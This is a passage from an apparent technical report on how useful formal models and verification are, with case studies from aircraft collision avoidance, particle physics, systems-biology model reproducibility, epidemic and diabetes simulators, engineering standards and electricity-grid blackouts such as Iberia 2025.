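Exhaustive checking should have a bigger advantage over random simulation when faults are rare. The team also studied a circuit designed to convert all its signal molecules to whichever of two types is more common at the start. If it starts with five of one type and one of the other, it converts them all to the minority type about 3% of the time. A model based on ordinary differential equations misses this error because it always converts them to the majority type. With more molecules, errors become so rare that random simulation would need an enormous number of runs to measure them. However, PRISM could not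 handle more than ten signal molecules, so it could not check the cases where simulation is least practical.

Small models can be useful to biologists. Lakin and colleagues mention a PRISM model of the fibroblast growth factor pathway, which carries signals in cells. The model contained few molecules, but experiments later confirmed its predictions.

### Unsafe advice in an aircraft system

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed for large aircraft. It gives pilots instructions to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, but never to turn. Its designers used a probabilistic model of aircraft movements to calculate the best advice in advance, then stored the results in a very large table. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) analysed the table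 with FAA funding while the system was still in development.

In a near collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. No advice can prevent every near collision, because the aircraft may already be too close. The team therefore looked for cases where they couldn't prove the table's advice safe but could prove other available advice safe.

They assumed that the other aircraft, the intruder, flies in a straight line. They also assumed that a pilot who receives an order to climb at speed *u* or faster accelerates upwards at a rate of at least *a*. Suppose the pilot reacts at once and the aircraft's vertical speed is *v*, which is below *u*. The lowest path that the pilot may take then has these heights after *t* seconds:

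- *vt* + *at*²/2 until the aircraft reaches speed *u*
- *ut* − (*u* − *v*)²/(2*a*) from then on

Every other permitted path lies on or above this one. The aircraft is therefore safe on all of them if the intruder stays more than 100 feet below the lowest path whenever the two are within 500 feet horizontally. A single curve bounds all the paths, as an enclosure would, but without widening. The continuous motion in this proof has three variables: horizontal distance, relative height and vertical speed.

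The team proved the result with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden decisions, and extended it to cover pilots who react late. They also turned the result into a simple arithmetic test and applied it to the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 stored combinations of seven quantities, including the distance between the aircraft, their speeds and the previous advice.

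About 2.3% of the combinations failed when the pilot took three seconds to react, and 2.4% failed when the pilot reacted immediately. In one failure, an aircraft is climbing at 50 feet a second, and an intruder 1,200 feet above is descending at the same speed. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet a second. If neither changed course, they would reach the same height after 12 seconds, still 1,840 feet apart. But the advice from the table is not to climb. The aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet, and the intruder passes only 67 feet below it about 22 seconds after the advice. The main cause appeared to be poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the designers began to improve them.

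The failure rates exaggerate the danger because the proof assumed that the pilot would follow the first piece of advice forever, whereas ACAS X can change its advice every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allowed for later corrections, which left between 32 million and 899 million failures, or 0.005% to 0.14% of the table, depending on how the pilot behaved. Even these figures don't show how often pilots would get bad advice, because the table has more points around dangerous positions and the test rejects some safe advice.

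In one of the remaining failures, the table's advice is to keep descending below an intruder that is descending faster, at 3,000 feet a minute. ACAS X can't order a descent faster than 2,500 feet a minute. An immediate order to climb would have prevented the near collision, but no later advice can.

Jeannin and colleagues report that the ACAS X team's simulations had independently found a case in which an order not to climb leads to a near collision. They mention no such overlap for the failures that later advice can't correct, so the exhaustive check may have added more there. They also turned failures into test encounters for the full system. This may be the best use of the method, since nobody can simulate every encounter and the formal analysis identifies the ones most worth trying.

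The 2016 comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The proofs also needed a lot of human work, mostly to simplify arithmetic with 18 variables. However, the safety conditions are general formulas, so the team can apply them to a new version of the table without repeating the proof. Reuse that takes so little work would help to justify the effort of building a formal model. Later work, including *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games* (2021), builds on this approach.

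None of this proves that ACAS X is safe. The comparison covered only the points stored in the table, but the system also interpolates between them. The model assumes perfect sensors and a single intruder with no avoidance system of its own.

### An error in particle physics

Lean is a language for writing mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) uses it to check a theorem about the two-Higgs-doublet model, a proposed extension of the Standard Model of particle physics. The theorem comes from *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, 2006). The model has eight real field values at each point in space, and 14 parameters set how the energy depends on them.

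The theorem concerns stability, which means that the potential energy *V* can't fall without limit. The eight field values affect *V* only through an overall size *K*, which is never negative, and a direction **k**, which consists of three numbers and has length at most 1:

*V* = *K* *J*₂(**k**) + *K*² *J*₄(**k**)

The parameters determine the functions *J*₂ and *J*₄. The 2006 paper claimed that the potential is stable if, in every direction, either *J*₄ is positive, or *J*₄ is zero and *J*₂ is not negative. This condition ensures that *V* has a lowest value in each direction, but there are infinitely many directions, and the lowest values may fall without limit from one direction to another.

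Tooby-Smith found a potential for which this happens. It has *J*₂ = *k*₂ and *J*₄ = (1 − *k*₁)², where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the first two components of **k**. When *J*₂ is negative and *J*₄ is positive, the lowest value of *V* in a direction is −*J*₂²/(4*J*₄). The table gives this value for directions of length 1 that approach the *k*₁ axis from the side where *k*₂ is negative:

| Angle from the *k*₁ axis | Lowest *V* in that direction |
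|---|---|
| 10° | −33 |
| 1° | −3,283 |
| 0.1° | about −328,000 |
| 0° | 0 |

The energy falls without limit as the angle shrinks, but *V* is always 0 at exactly zero degrees, so checking each direction separately reveals no problem. In the corrected theorem, *J*₄ must never be negative, and a single constant *c* must satisfy *J*₂² ≤ 4*cJ*₄ in every direction where *J*₂ is negative. Maniatis and colleagues have since added the missing condition to their paper and thanked Tooby-Smith for pointing it out.

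Ordinary numerical tests would probably have missed this error, because the original theorem fails only for some potentials exactly on the boundary between stable and unstable, and randomly chosen parameters have essentially no chance of landing there. Physicists had apparently missed it too, although they had used the paper as a standard reference for 20 years. Tooby-Smith had expected the formalisation to be a "tick-box exercise". He rarely used AI for it but could build on Mathlib and Physlib, shared Lean libraries for mathematics and physics.

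Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of an error that only formal reasoning was likely to catch. But Tooby-Smith expects the error to have little impact on later research, partly because many physicists look only at the *J*₄ part of the potential when they study stability, and the error doesn't affect that part.

### Size and selection

All four problems are small, and the researchers usually found a way to make them smaller. They checked a worst-case path instead of every path an aircraft might take, and reduced eight field values to four numbers. Such shortcuts may not exist for a power grid with thousands of connected variables. If proofs never get much beyond this size, formal models could still help people check a component or a published derivation, but they couldn't rule out a national blackout. In the no-proofs outcome, checks like Tooby-Smith's might still be possible,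 but analyses like the one for ACAS X would not.

These cases probably also make formal analysis look more productive than it is, because researchers have more reason to publish an error than a clean result. Suppose 100 teams each analyse a model and ten find a serious error. If all ten publish but only nine of the other 90 do, more than half of the 19 published papers will report an error, even though only 10% of the analyses found one.

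Some of Lakin's co-authors had helped to create PRISM, some of Jeannin's had helped to create KeYmaera X, and Tooby-Smith had helped to create Physlib, so a grid operator's engineers would take longer to get results with the same tools. The effort reported for each case also excludes the years spent building the tools.

The Higgs case is less vulnerable to selection bias. Tooby-Smith chose the 2006 paper because he thought it would be easy to formalise and unlikely to contain an error. It was also one of the first research-level physics papers that anyone had tried to formalise, so he worries that similar errors are common. One error is too little evidence to tell whether they are. If it came from ten attempts, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. Physlib's contributors could narrow that range by listing every paper they try to formalise, including those in which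 they find nothing wrong.

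## Audits of models used in biology, medicine and engineering

The curators of BioModels, a public database of mathematical models of living systems, recorded the result each time they tried to get a published model to work, whether they succeeded or failed. *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling* (Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues, 2021) describes the results for 455 models.

### Half the published models did not work as described

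Each of the 455 models is a set of ordinary differential equations, like the hospital model, and tracks between 3 and 200 quantities. About 1,400 scientists produced the models, which appeared in 152 journals, according to *Model Integration in Computational Biology*. In most cases a curator read the paper, wrote its equations in the standard Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML) file format, and ran the file in different software from the authors' own. A model passed if it reproduced at least one of the paper's main figures. This took about a week per model, or roughly nine years of work in total.

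| Outcome | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worked from the published description | 233 | 51% |
| Worked after a curator corrected a mistake | 40 | 9% |
| Worked after the authors helped | 13 | 3% |
| Never worked | 169 | 37% |

The curators tried to contact the authors of 90 models and heard back about 27.

The true failure rate is probably higher, because the curators tended to skip models that looked hopeless at first sight. Other estimates are much higher but less reliable. *Making PBPK models more reproducible in practice* repeats a claim, originally from a personal communication, that over 95% of more than 1,200 models failed. *JSim, an open-source modeling system for data analysis* reports that five of about 1,000 curated models needed no correction. Counting every error in a paper gives a higher failure rate than checking whether one figure can be reproduced.

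Tiwari and colleagues identified a cause for 99 of the 169 models that never worked. Their overlapping counts imply that 63 papers had left out only parameter values or starting levels. Another 36 had inconsistent equations, and 12 of those had also left out values or levels. The other 70 failures are unexplained, though the curators suspect errors in the printed values or equations.

An exact modelling language would have exposed the 63 omissions, because a computer can't run a model with a blank where a number should be. So would almost any working code, if the authors had published it. The errors that curators managed to correct are a harder test:

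- A missing term or a wrong sign often breaks a balance between flows. Software that generates both ends of a flow from one function, as in the stock and flow diagrams, prevents many of these slips.
- Typing 0.01 instead of 0.001 produces a perfectly valid model with the wrong behaviour.
- Writing micromoles instead of nanomoles makes a concentration 1,000 times too large. A unit checker would accept it, since both are legitimate units of concentration.

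In a rough comparison, 37 (56%) of the 66 models submitted in SBML worked directly, as did 196 (50%) of the 389 that curators encoded by hand. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. An exact file format therefore seems to have helped much less than its supporters might expect.

Tiwari and colleagues also scored 110 of the models on a checklist that includes listing all the parameters, sharing the code and using a standard format. Models with at least four points had 4.6 times the odds of being reproducible, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 12.4. Some of that difference must reflect the modellers themselves, because a careful modeller is likely both to do these things and to make fewer mistakes.

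### Exact files that nobody had run

SBML describes a model but not how to run an experiment on it, such as how long to simulate it and which parameters to change. A second format, SED-ML, supplies those instructions. In *Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository*, Smith, Malik-Sheriff and colleagues (2025) tested SED-ML on 1,055 models that curators had already checked by hand.

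About half the database entries came with a SED-ML file, but almost all of those files were broken. They pointed the simulator to a file called "model.xml", which did not exist, because the program that wrote them had no access to the model's real file name. Anyone who tried to run one would have noticed the error immediately. Only five files, which somebody had written by hand, avoided the problem.

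The team repaired the files, wrote basic ones for 579 models that had none, and ran everything on five simulators. At least two simulators agreed on 88% of the models. But the basic files only run each model for ten units of time, so agreement on those doesn't show that anyone can reproduce the published figures.

Some disagreements came from the simulators. COPASI and Tellurium both had an "absolute tolerance" setting, which limits the numerical error a solver will accept, with a default of 10⁻¹². COPASI multiplied the tolerance by each quantity's starting value, while Tellurium used it unchanged. Tellurium produced negative concentrations on one model, and its developers fixed this by adopting COPASI's method. The SED-ML standard also had gaps, and the project led to more than 100 changes in its specification.

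This is good evidence for exact semantics, if they cover the solver's settings as well as the equations. It is also a warning for ARIA's programme, because a precise language did not help until people ran the same files on several independent programs. About 280 software tools already support SBML, so biologists would need a strong reason to switch.

None of this work involved comparing the models with living cells. Five simulators can agree perfectly on a model that gets the biology wrong.

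### How uncertainty grew in CovidSim

Governments that use an epidemic model also need to know how confident to be in its predictions. CovidSim, from Imperial College London, simulates individual people who meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces. Its results played an important part in the British government's move towards suppressing COVID-19 in March 2020.

The code has 940 input parameters, and each of the original projections used a single value for each. Independent analysts later examined how much the projections would change if some of those values varied. Many of the parameters were irrelevant, such as settings for vaccines that did not yet exist. With advice from the Imperial team, the analysts tested 60 parameters and kept the 19 that mattered most. They gave each of the 19 a uniform distribution, with limits based on data or expert judgement.

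Testing just three values of each parameter in every combination would have taken 3¹⁹ runs, or about 1.2 billion. With an adaptive method that concentrates on the parameters with the largest effects, the analysts needed only 3,000 runs per scenario.

They measured uncertainty by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Both scenarios combined school and university closures, case isolation, household quarantine and social distancing. The closures and distancing switched on and off with the weekly number of new intensive-care cases. *R*₀ is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune.

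| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| *R*₀ | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases that switch measures on / off | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| Average variation in the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average variation in predicted deaths | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Amplification | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |

Any model of a growing epidemic will amplify uncertainty to some extent, because small differences in the growth rate compound every day. A better modelling language can show this amplification but can't remove it.

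In the stricter scenario, Imperial's original projection was 8,700 deaths. When the inputs varied, the average projection was nearly twice as high, and the model gave some chance of a death toll five or six times as high. In the looser scenario, a single run with the original values reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but runs with other plausible values reached that number in under 200 days. This difference in timing would have mattered to a minister deciding when to open a field hospital.

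Just three parameters accounted for about half of the variation in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one: the time between infection and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with suspected infections isolated themselves. This may be the analysis's most useful result, since it shows which parameters are most worth measuring.

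However, even the wider ranges did not match the deaths that Britain recorded. The simulated epidemic took off too slowly in both scenarios, probably because the real one had started earlier than the model assumed. The analysts had held *R*₀, the intervention triggers and the model's structure fixed, so their ranges left out errors in any of these. A set of probability distributions, of the kind Dalrymple wants, would have the same defect unless someone made the starting date uncertain.

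The Imperial team's main message was that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. It had not claimed that its projections would match the following months' deaths. A ranking of policies can stay the same even when the totals are very uncertain, as in the school-closure example, where the unknown growth rate cancelled out. The analysts did not test whether the ranking held, because both of their scenarios used the same four measures. Their analysis therefore shows that ministers saw too narrow a range of outcomes, but not that they chose the wrong policy.

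The analysts also found that the original software reproduced the published results exactly on one cloud service but not on a Linux machine. An exact semantics should prevent this kind of failure, which matters much less than the missing range of death tolls.

### A diabetes simulator that replaced animal trials

The UVA/Padova simulator, from the University of Virginia and the University of Padua, is useful even though it has no formal proof. It models people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make too little insulin to control their blood glucose. Engineers use it to test the "artificial pancreas", a device in which an algorithm reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of these algorithms.

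The simulator's developers had to represent the equipment as well as the patients. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) describes simulated errors for three glucose sensors and simulated insulin delivery from two pumps. The virtual patients are 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, each with different metabolic parameters drawn from distributions that describe real patients. The main evidence for the simulator was that it adequately represented the glucose swings doctors had observed in patients after test meals.

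The simulator is small enough to run many times. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* describes a later version with 13 differential equations and 36 parameters for each patient. One day of treatment takes less than two seconds to simulate, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so an engineer can simulate a day for all 300 patients in under ten minutes. UVA Health's *Artificial pancreas could revolutionize treatment of type 1 diabetes* gives the university's own estimate that starting human tests without animal trials cut development from several years to six months.

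In early clinical trials, automatic control reduced episodes of low glucose at night from 23 to 5, compared with ordinary treatment, and raised overnight time in the target range from 64% to 78%. These results show that a controller tested in simulation could help patients. They are weaker evidence about the simulator, because the same controller might also have passed animal trials.

The acceptance was reasonable largely because the simulator's role was limited. Its results determined which controllers went on to supervised tests in people, and those tests could catch its mistakes. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients. Simulation mainly helps engineers rule out poor designs and test extreme situations that would be dangerous to try on people.

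The 2008 version of the simulator underestimated low glucose, a serious fault in a tool for testing insulin doses. Suppose a controller caused no dangerous lows in any of the 300 virtual patients. A standard statistical rule would put the risk below 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence, but only for patients who respond as the virtual ones do. If the virtual patients are too resistant to low glucose, the 1% figure is misleading, and simulating more of them would not correct the error.

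The developers corrected the fault in 2013 by changing how insulin acts at low glucose levels and adding glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports that Visentin and colleagues, who included some of the developers, then validated the new version. Both the 2008 and 2013 versions gave the same glucose response to a meal at breakfast and at dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that the 2017 version added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day, and that its results closely matched readings from patients' glucose sensors. The developers needed measurements of patients to make these repairs, and could not have obtained them by checking the equations for consistency.

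*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the simulator also leaves out physical activity, and describes a competing simulator, built with data from 20 patients, that includes it.

*In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes how researchers have since extended the UVA/Padova simulator to new uses, including tests of glucose sensors and modified forms of insulin. In January 2026, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* reported a test of a controller based on deep reinforcement learning, using ten virtual adults and ten virtual children in an open-source version of the simulator. This is close to what guaranteed-safe AI proposes, since researchers check a learned controller against an explicit model of the patient before any real person uses it, but they test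 the controller instead of proving it safe.

The simulator is the clearest example so far of a readable model that was worth building without safety proofs. Its usefulness can't be counted towards the stand-alone value of ARIA's models, because diabetes researchers built it for their own purposes with ordinary tools.

### What engineers already have

Mechanical and electrical engineers have had a language for joining models since the late 1990s. Modelica describes each component by equations and gives it connectors, which carry two kinds of variable. When an engineer joins three electrical components at a point, the software sets their voltages equal and makes their currents add up to zero:

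*v*₁ = *v*₂ = *v*₃ and *i*₁ + *i*₂ + *i*₃ = 0

The same rule works for temperature and heat flow, or for pressure and the flow of a liquid. Modelica tools can also check units and whether a model has as many equations as unknowns. For physical systems, this covers a good part of what ARIA wants from composition. Modelica is less helpful with uncertainty, because a parameter normally has one value, perhaps with a permitted minimum and maximum. Its specification is also largely in English prose, so two tools could interpret a model differently.

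The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), first released in 2010, lets engineers connect models from different software. A supplier packages a model as a file that contains compiled code and a machine-readable list of its inputs and outputs. A carmaker can then run a supplier's engine model without seeing the equations. This protects the supplier's trade secrets, but it also prevents outside experts from reading and correcting the model.

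In one common arrangement, each model runs separately and the programs swap values at intervals. This can introduce errors that neither model contains. Suppose a block at 100 degrees warms another at 0 degrees that has twice the heat capacity. Heat flows at one unit a minute for each degree of difference, and the hot block cools by one degree for each unit it loses. If the programs swap temperatures only once a minute, each assumes that the other block stays at its starting temperature in the meantime:

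| Time between swaps | Heat lost by the hot block | Heat gained by the cold block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 63.2 | 78.7 |
| 0.1 minutes | 9.5 | 9.8 |

After one minute, the joined model has created more than 15 units of heat from nothing. Swapping values more often reduces the error but takes more computing time. A unit check would miss the error, but the software check Ammann suggests, which confirms that a connection creates no energy, would catch it. This is therefore a practical problem that more exact composition could solve.

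The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) deals with whether a model is good enough to rely on. Its V&V 20 standard, for fluid flow and heat transfer, compares the difference between simulation and experiment with the combined uncertainty of the comparison:

*u* = √(*u*²(numerical) + *u*²(inputs) + *u*²(measurement))

If a model predicts 85 degrees, an experiment gives 80, and the three uncertainties are 1, 2 and 2 degrees, then *u* is 3 degrees. The model's own error is probably between 2 and 8 degrees. An engineer can use this range to correct the model or to decide how large a safety margin to leave.

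V&V 40, ASME's 2018 standard for medical devices, bases the amount of evidence a model needs on the decision it will inform. The developer states exactly what the model is for, then judges how much it will influence the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. The diabetes simulator strongly influenced which controllers reached human tests, but the supervision of those tests limited the harm it could do. It would need much stronger evidence if its results alone allowed a device onto the market.

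### What the National Academies found missing

A digital twin is a model that engineers keep up to date with data from one particular object, such as an aircraft engine, and use to make decisions about it. *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), by an expert committee of the US National Academies, reports that the people who briefed the committee generally felt that publicity about digital twins had run ahead of the evidence.

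Several of the committee's findings support the case for a better modelling language. Methods for judging accuracy are mature for some models of a single component or discipline, but less mature for models that combine several. The difficulty of connecting the digital twins of separate components limits how quickly a twin of a whole complex system can be built, especially when the components are modelled at different levels of detail. Nobody had made a concerted effort to identify which software and methods could be transferred between disciplines. The National Academies also warn that joining the elements of a twin can make the whole twin unstable.

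The committee also found no common standard for reporting how developers had checked a model and measured its uncertainty. It wanted every prediction to come with a level of confidence. ASME's methods can provide this for a model that stays the same, but a digital twin keeps changing as engineers replace sensors, parts wear out and software updates the model. Because a validation from last year may no longer apply, the committee called for validation to continue as long as the twin is in use.

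Other problems have little to do with how people write models. Many possible uses need more computing power than is available. Companies disagree about who owns the data and who is liable for mistakes. Developers and funders have also paid little attention to maintenance, and the committee recommended that federal agencies budget for maintaining twins after they are built. An exact language might make maintenance cheaper, but it would still need funding.

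### What regulators ask for

Regulators have moved towards accepting more simulation, and their approach resembles V&V 40. In November 2023, the FDA finalised guidance for companies that use physics-based or mechanistic models to support a medical device. They should define the model's purpose, assess the risk of relying on it and supply evidence in proportion to that risk. In December 2022, Congress removed the legal requirement to test drugs on animals and listed computer models among the alternatives. A draft international guideline on drug-development models, ICH M15, followed in late 2024 and also includes an assessment of the model's influence and the consequences of error.

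The FDA extended similar reasoning to machine learning in January 2025, with draft guidance on AI models that support decisions about drugs. A developer can therefore use evidence to justify a learned model without making the model readable. None of these documents requires a formal proof or an exact modelling language for a model to be accepted.

Acceptance on such terms can last. In September 2026, *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* still described the UVA/Padova simulator as the gold standard for testing artificial-pancreas algorithms. To replace it with a formal model, a developer would have to show that the new model matches patients more closely, because exactness alone would not satisfy a regulator.

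Even without safety proofs, formal models could make a regulator's work easier, because staff could rerun a company's simulation on independent software and trace a prediction to the assumption behind it. Companies might not allow this, though, because they care a lot about being able to hide their equations.

### Which faults a formal language would cure

The table groups the main faults by the remedy that would help most. Some faults need more than one remedy. For example, writing a model in an exact language can reveal that a parameter is missing, but only the model's authors or a new experiment can supply the value.

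| Main cure | Fault | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Exact semantics | Missing parameters and starting values | At least 63 published biology models |
| Exact semantics | One setting with two meanings | COPASI and Tellurium |
| Exact semantics | Results that depend on the computer | The original CovidSim |
| Exact semantics, with a conservation check | Energy created by a connection | Simulations that swap values at intervals |
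| Explicit uncertainty | One projection that conceals a wide range | CovidSim's death tolls |
| Explicit uncertainty | No indication of which inputs matter most | CovidSim's 940 parameters |
| Better data | Epidemic assumed to start too late | CovidSim |
| Better data | Too few cases of low glucose, and no daily rhythm | Early versions of the diabetes simulator |
| None of these | Misplaced decimal points that leave a valid model | Published biology models |
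| None of these | Files that nobody runs | SED-ML files in BioModels |
| None of these | No money for maintenance and no agreement on ownership | Digital twins |

Existing tools already provide much of what the table credits to exact semantics and explicit uncertainty. Biologists could publish complete SBML files today, and the CovidSim analysts used general-purpose software that treats a model as a black box. A new language is most likely to help where models from different fields are joined, because Modelica and SBML each serve their own users and the National Academies found the methods for joined models least developed. Power grids are a demanding test of that benefit, since their operators have relied on joined models for decades and faults in those models have contributed to blackouts.

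## The operating record of electricity grids and linked infrastructure

Electricity grids are a good test of whether explicit models help people plan. Engineers agree about the physics, operators use the models every day, and official investigators examine the large failures. ARIA also named grid balancing as a leading application for its programme.

### What operators ask of a grid model

A power-flow model represents the grid as a set of buses, which are the points where lines, generators and customers meet. It calculates the voltage at each bus and the flow along each line. A simplified version, called DC power flow, assumes that every voltage stays at its normal value. The flow from bus *i* to bus *j* is then

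*flow* = (θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*)/*x*

where each θ is the phase angle at a bus (how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of a common reference) and *x* is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. A computer can solve these linear equations very quickly. They can't reveal a voltage problem, though, because they assume that there isn't one. The full version, AC power flow, can.

Planners then remove components one at a time to check that the grid would survive the loss of any one of them, a rule called N-1. Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 400 MW, carry 900 MW between two regions. Each line carries 300 MW, but if one fails, the other two have to carry 450 MW each, which is more than their rating. The safe limit is therefore 800 MW, although the three lines could carry 1,200 MW. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 single failures to check but about 50 million pairs,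 so planners usually check only the pairs they consider risky.

Power flow describes a steady state. To find out what happens in the seconds after a fault, engineers run a dynamic simulation of the generators and their controls. Generators in distant regions can swing against each other, rather like weights joined by springs. The damping ratio ζ measures how quickly a swing dies away, and each cycle multiplies its size by

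exp(−2πζ/√(1 − ζ²))

With a damping ratio of 20%, about 28% of the swing is left after one cycle. With 5%, about 73% is left. If the ratio is negative, the swing grows.

All these models have been wrong at important moments:

| Event | What planners expected | What happened | Main gap in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western North America, August 1996 | Power swings would die away | They grew until the grid split | Poor representation of loads and controls |
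| Odessa, Texas, 2021 and 2022 | Solar plants would keep running through a nearby fault | Many cut their output | Inverter behaviour and settings |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Generators would hold the voltage down | Voltage rose and generators disconnected | Assumed compliance, protection settings, unseen small generators |

### Swings that grew in 1996

On 10 August 1996, a heavily loaded line in Oregon sagged into a tree. Other lines failed, and protection equipment wrongly disconnected generators at McNary Dam on the Columbia River. Power swings on the lines to California grew until the western grid broke into four islands. About 7.5 million customers lost power, some for up to nine hours.

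When engineers replayed these events in the standard planning model, the swings died away. Dmitry Kosterev, Carson Taylor and William Mittelstadt, of the Bonneville Power Administration, described how they repaired the model in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999). They changed how it represented customers' electric motors and the controls on a long direct-current line. They also corrected its representation of governors, which adjust a turbine's power when the grid's frequency changes, because some large plants had barely responded when the model predicted they would. Some of the model's equations were too simple, and some of its data did not match how the equipment behaved in practice.

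After enough changes, the simulation matched the recordings. This did not prove that the changes were correct, since several combinations might reproduce one event equally well. The Western Systems Coordinating Council, which set the region's reliability rules, therefore had generator owners test their machines and supply models based on the results. It also lowered the limit on power flowing to California until engineers understood the grid better.

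### Solar plants near Odessa

On 9 May 2021, a fault at a gas plant near Odessa caused solar plants across a wide area of Texas to cut their output by about 1,100 MW. They should have kept running, because the fault was ordinary and protection cleared it as designed. A similar fault on 4 June 2022 cut solar output by about 1,700 MW and conventional plants' output by more than 800 MW. The total loss of 2,555 MW was 93% of the largest sudden loss the Texas grid is designed to withstand.

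The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, investigated both events with its Texas counterpart. Solar panels feed the grid through inverters, whose software controls when they disconnect. Some inverters disconnected because of a brief overvoltage or a surge of current, and others because they could no longer track the grid's phase angle. Some plants stayed connected, but their controllers restored power too slowly. The studies used to approve the plants' connection to the grid had not predicted any of this.

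One reason was that planners usually simulate a whole region with models that average the voltage over a cycle, which lasts about 17 milliseconds in Texas. A one-millisecond spike can make an inverter disconnect, but the averaging hides such a spike. Electromagnetic transient models use much shorter time steps and can represent these spikes, but they take far longer to run.

The other reason was that owners had supplied models whose settings did not match the equipment they installed. A more detailed simulation would not correct a wrong disconnection threshold. As with the published biology models, a formal language would reveal a missing threshold but not a plausible wrong one.

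In October 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) responded to these and similar events with Order 901. It told NERC to write standards for inverter-based generators in three batches:

- **Performance, due in November 2024.** These standards cover riding through faults, recording disturbances and investigating unexpected losses of output. FERC approved them in 2025 as PRC-028, PRC-029 and PRC-030.
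- **Data and model validation, due in November 2025.** NERC's work here includes a rewritten MOD-026, under which owners have to check their models against the behaviour of the real plant.
- **Planning and operational studies, due in November 2026.**

FERC wants the full set of Order 901 standards in force by 2030. NERC already issued its highest level of alert in May 2025, on how inverter-based plants perform and how owners model them. Order 901 requires owners to do the validation that any formal model of a grid would need, but it does not require proofs or a new modelling language.

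### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected 55 million people, according to *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026). ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. The panel's report, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (ENTSO-E, 2025), calls it the first blackout of its kind because the cause was excessive voltage.

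Voltage on a grid depends heavily on reactive power, the energy that alternating current moves back and forth between lines and equipment without delivering it to anyone. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, while heavily loaded lines absorb it. Operators can absorb more by connecting devices called shunt reactors or by having generators absorb it.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, works out each day how many conventional plants must run to control the voltage. On the evening of 27 April, the owner of a unit in Andalusia declared it unavailable. The next morning, Red Eléctrica assessed the grid's security and concluded that the unit did not need replacing for the rest of the day. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) explains that such calculations always assume that every plant follows the rules on voltage control.

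At 12:03, power on the grid began to oscillate 0.6 times a second, and did so for almost five minutes. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) traces the oscillation to a solar plant in Badajoz, probably with a fault in its controls. Meanwhile, the damping of a slower swing between Iberia and the rest of Europe fell from 20% to 5%. By the formula above, the time that swing would take to shrink to a tenth of its size rose from 9 seconds to about 37.

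Operators responded by connecting more lines and cutting exports to France. Both steps helped calm the oscillations, but they also left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of wind and solar power. Two more groups of plants disconnected within about 20 seconds, and by 12:33:18 Spain had lost 2.5 GW of generation. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the rest. Automatic defences in Spain and Portugal disconnected customers, as they would in a shortage of generation, but this could not correct the excess voltage.

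ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (March 2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of causes. Several of these were differences between the grid in the operator's calculations and the actual grid that day.

Conventional plants helped less than expected. Some did not meet the requirement to follow their reactive-power target at least 75% of the time. The rule set no response time, and plants faced no penalty for missing the target. According to Balkan Green Energy News, a Spanish government committee found that some units produced reactive power when they should have absorbed it.

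**Most renewable plants could not respond to voltage.** Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. Suppose a solar plant absorbs 1 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) for every 5 MW it generates. If it cuts its output from 500 MW to 200 MW because the market price has fallen, it absorbs 40 Mvar instead of 100, even if the voltage is already too high. Planners knew about this rule, so the model could represent it.

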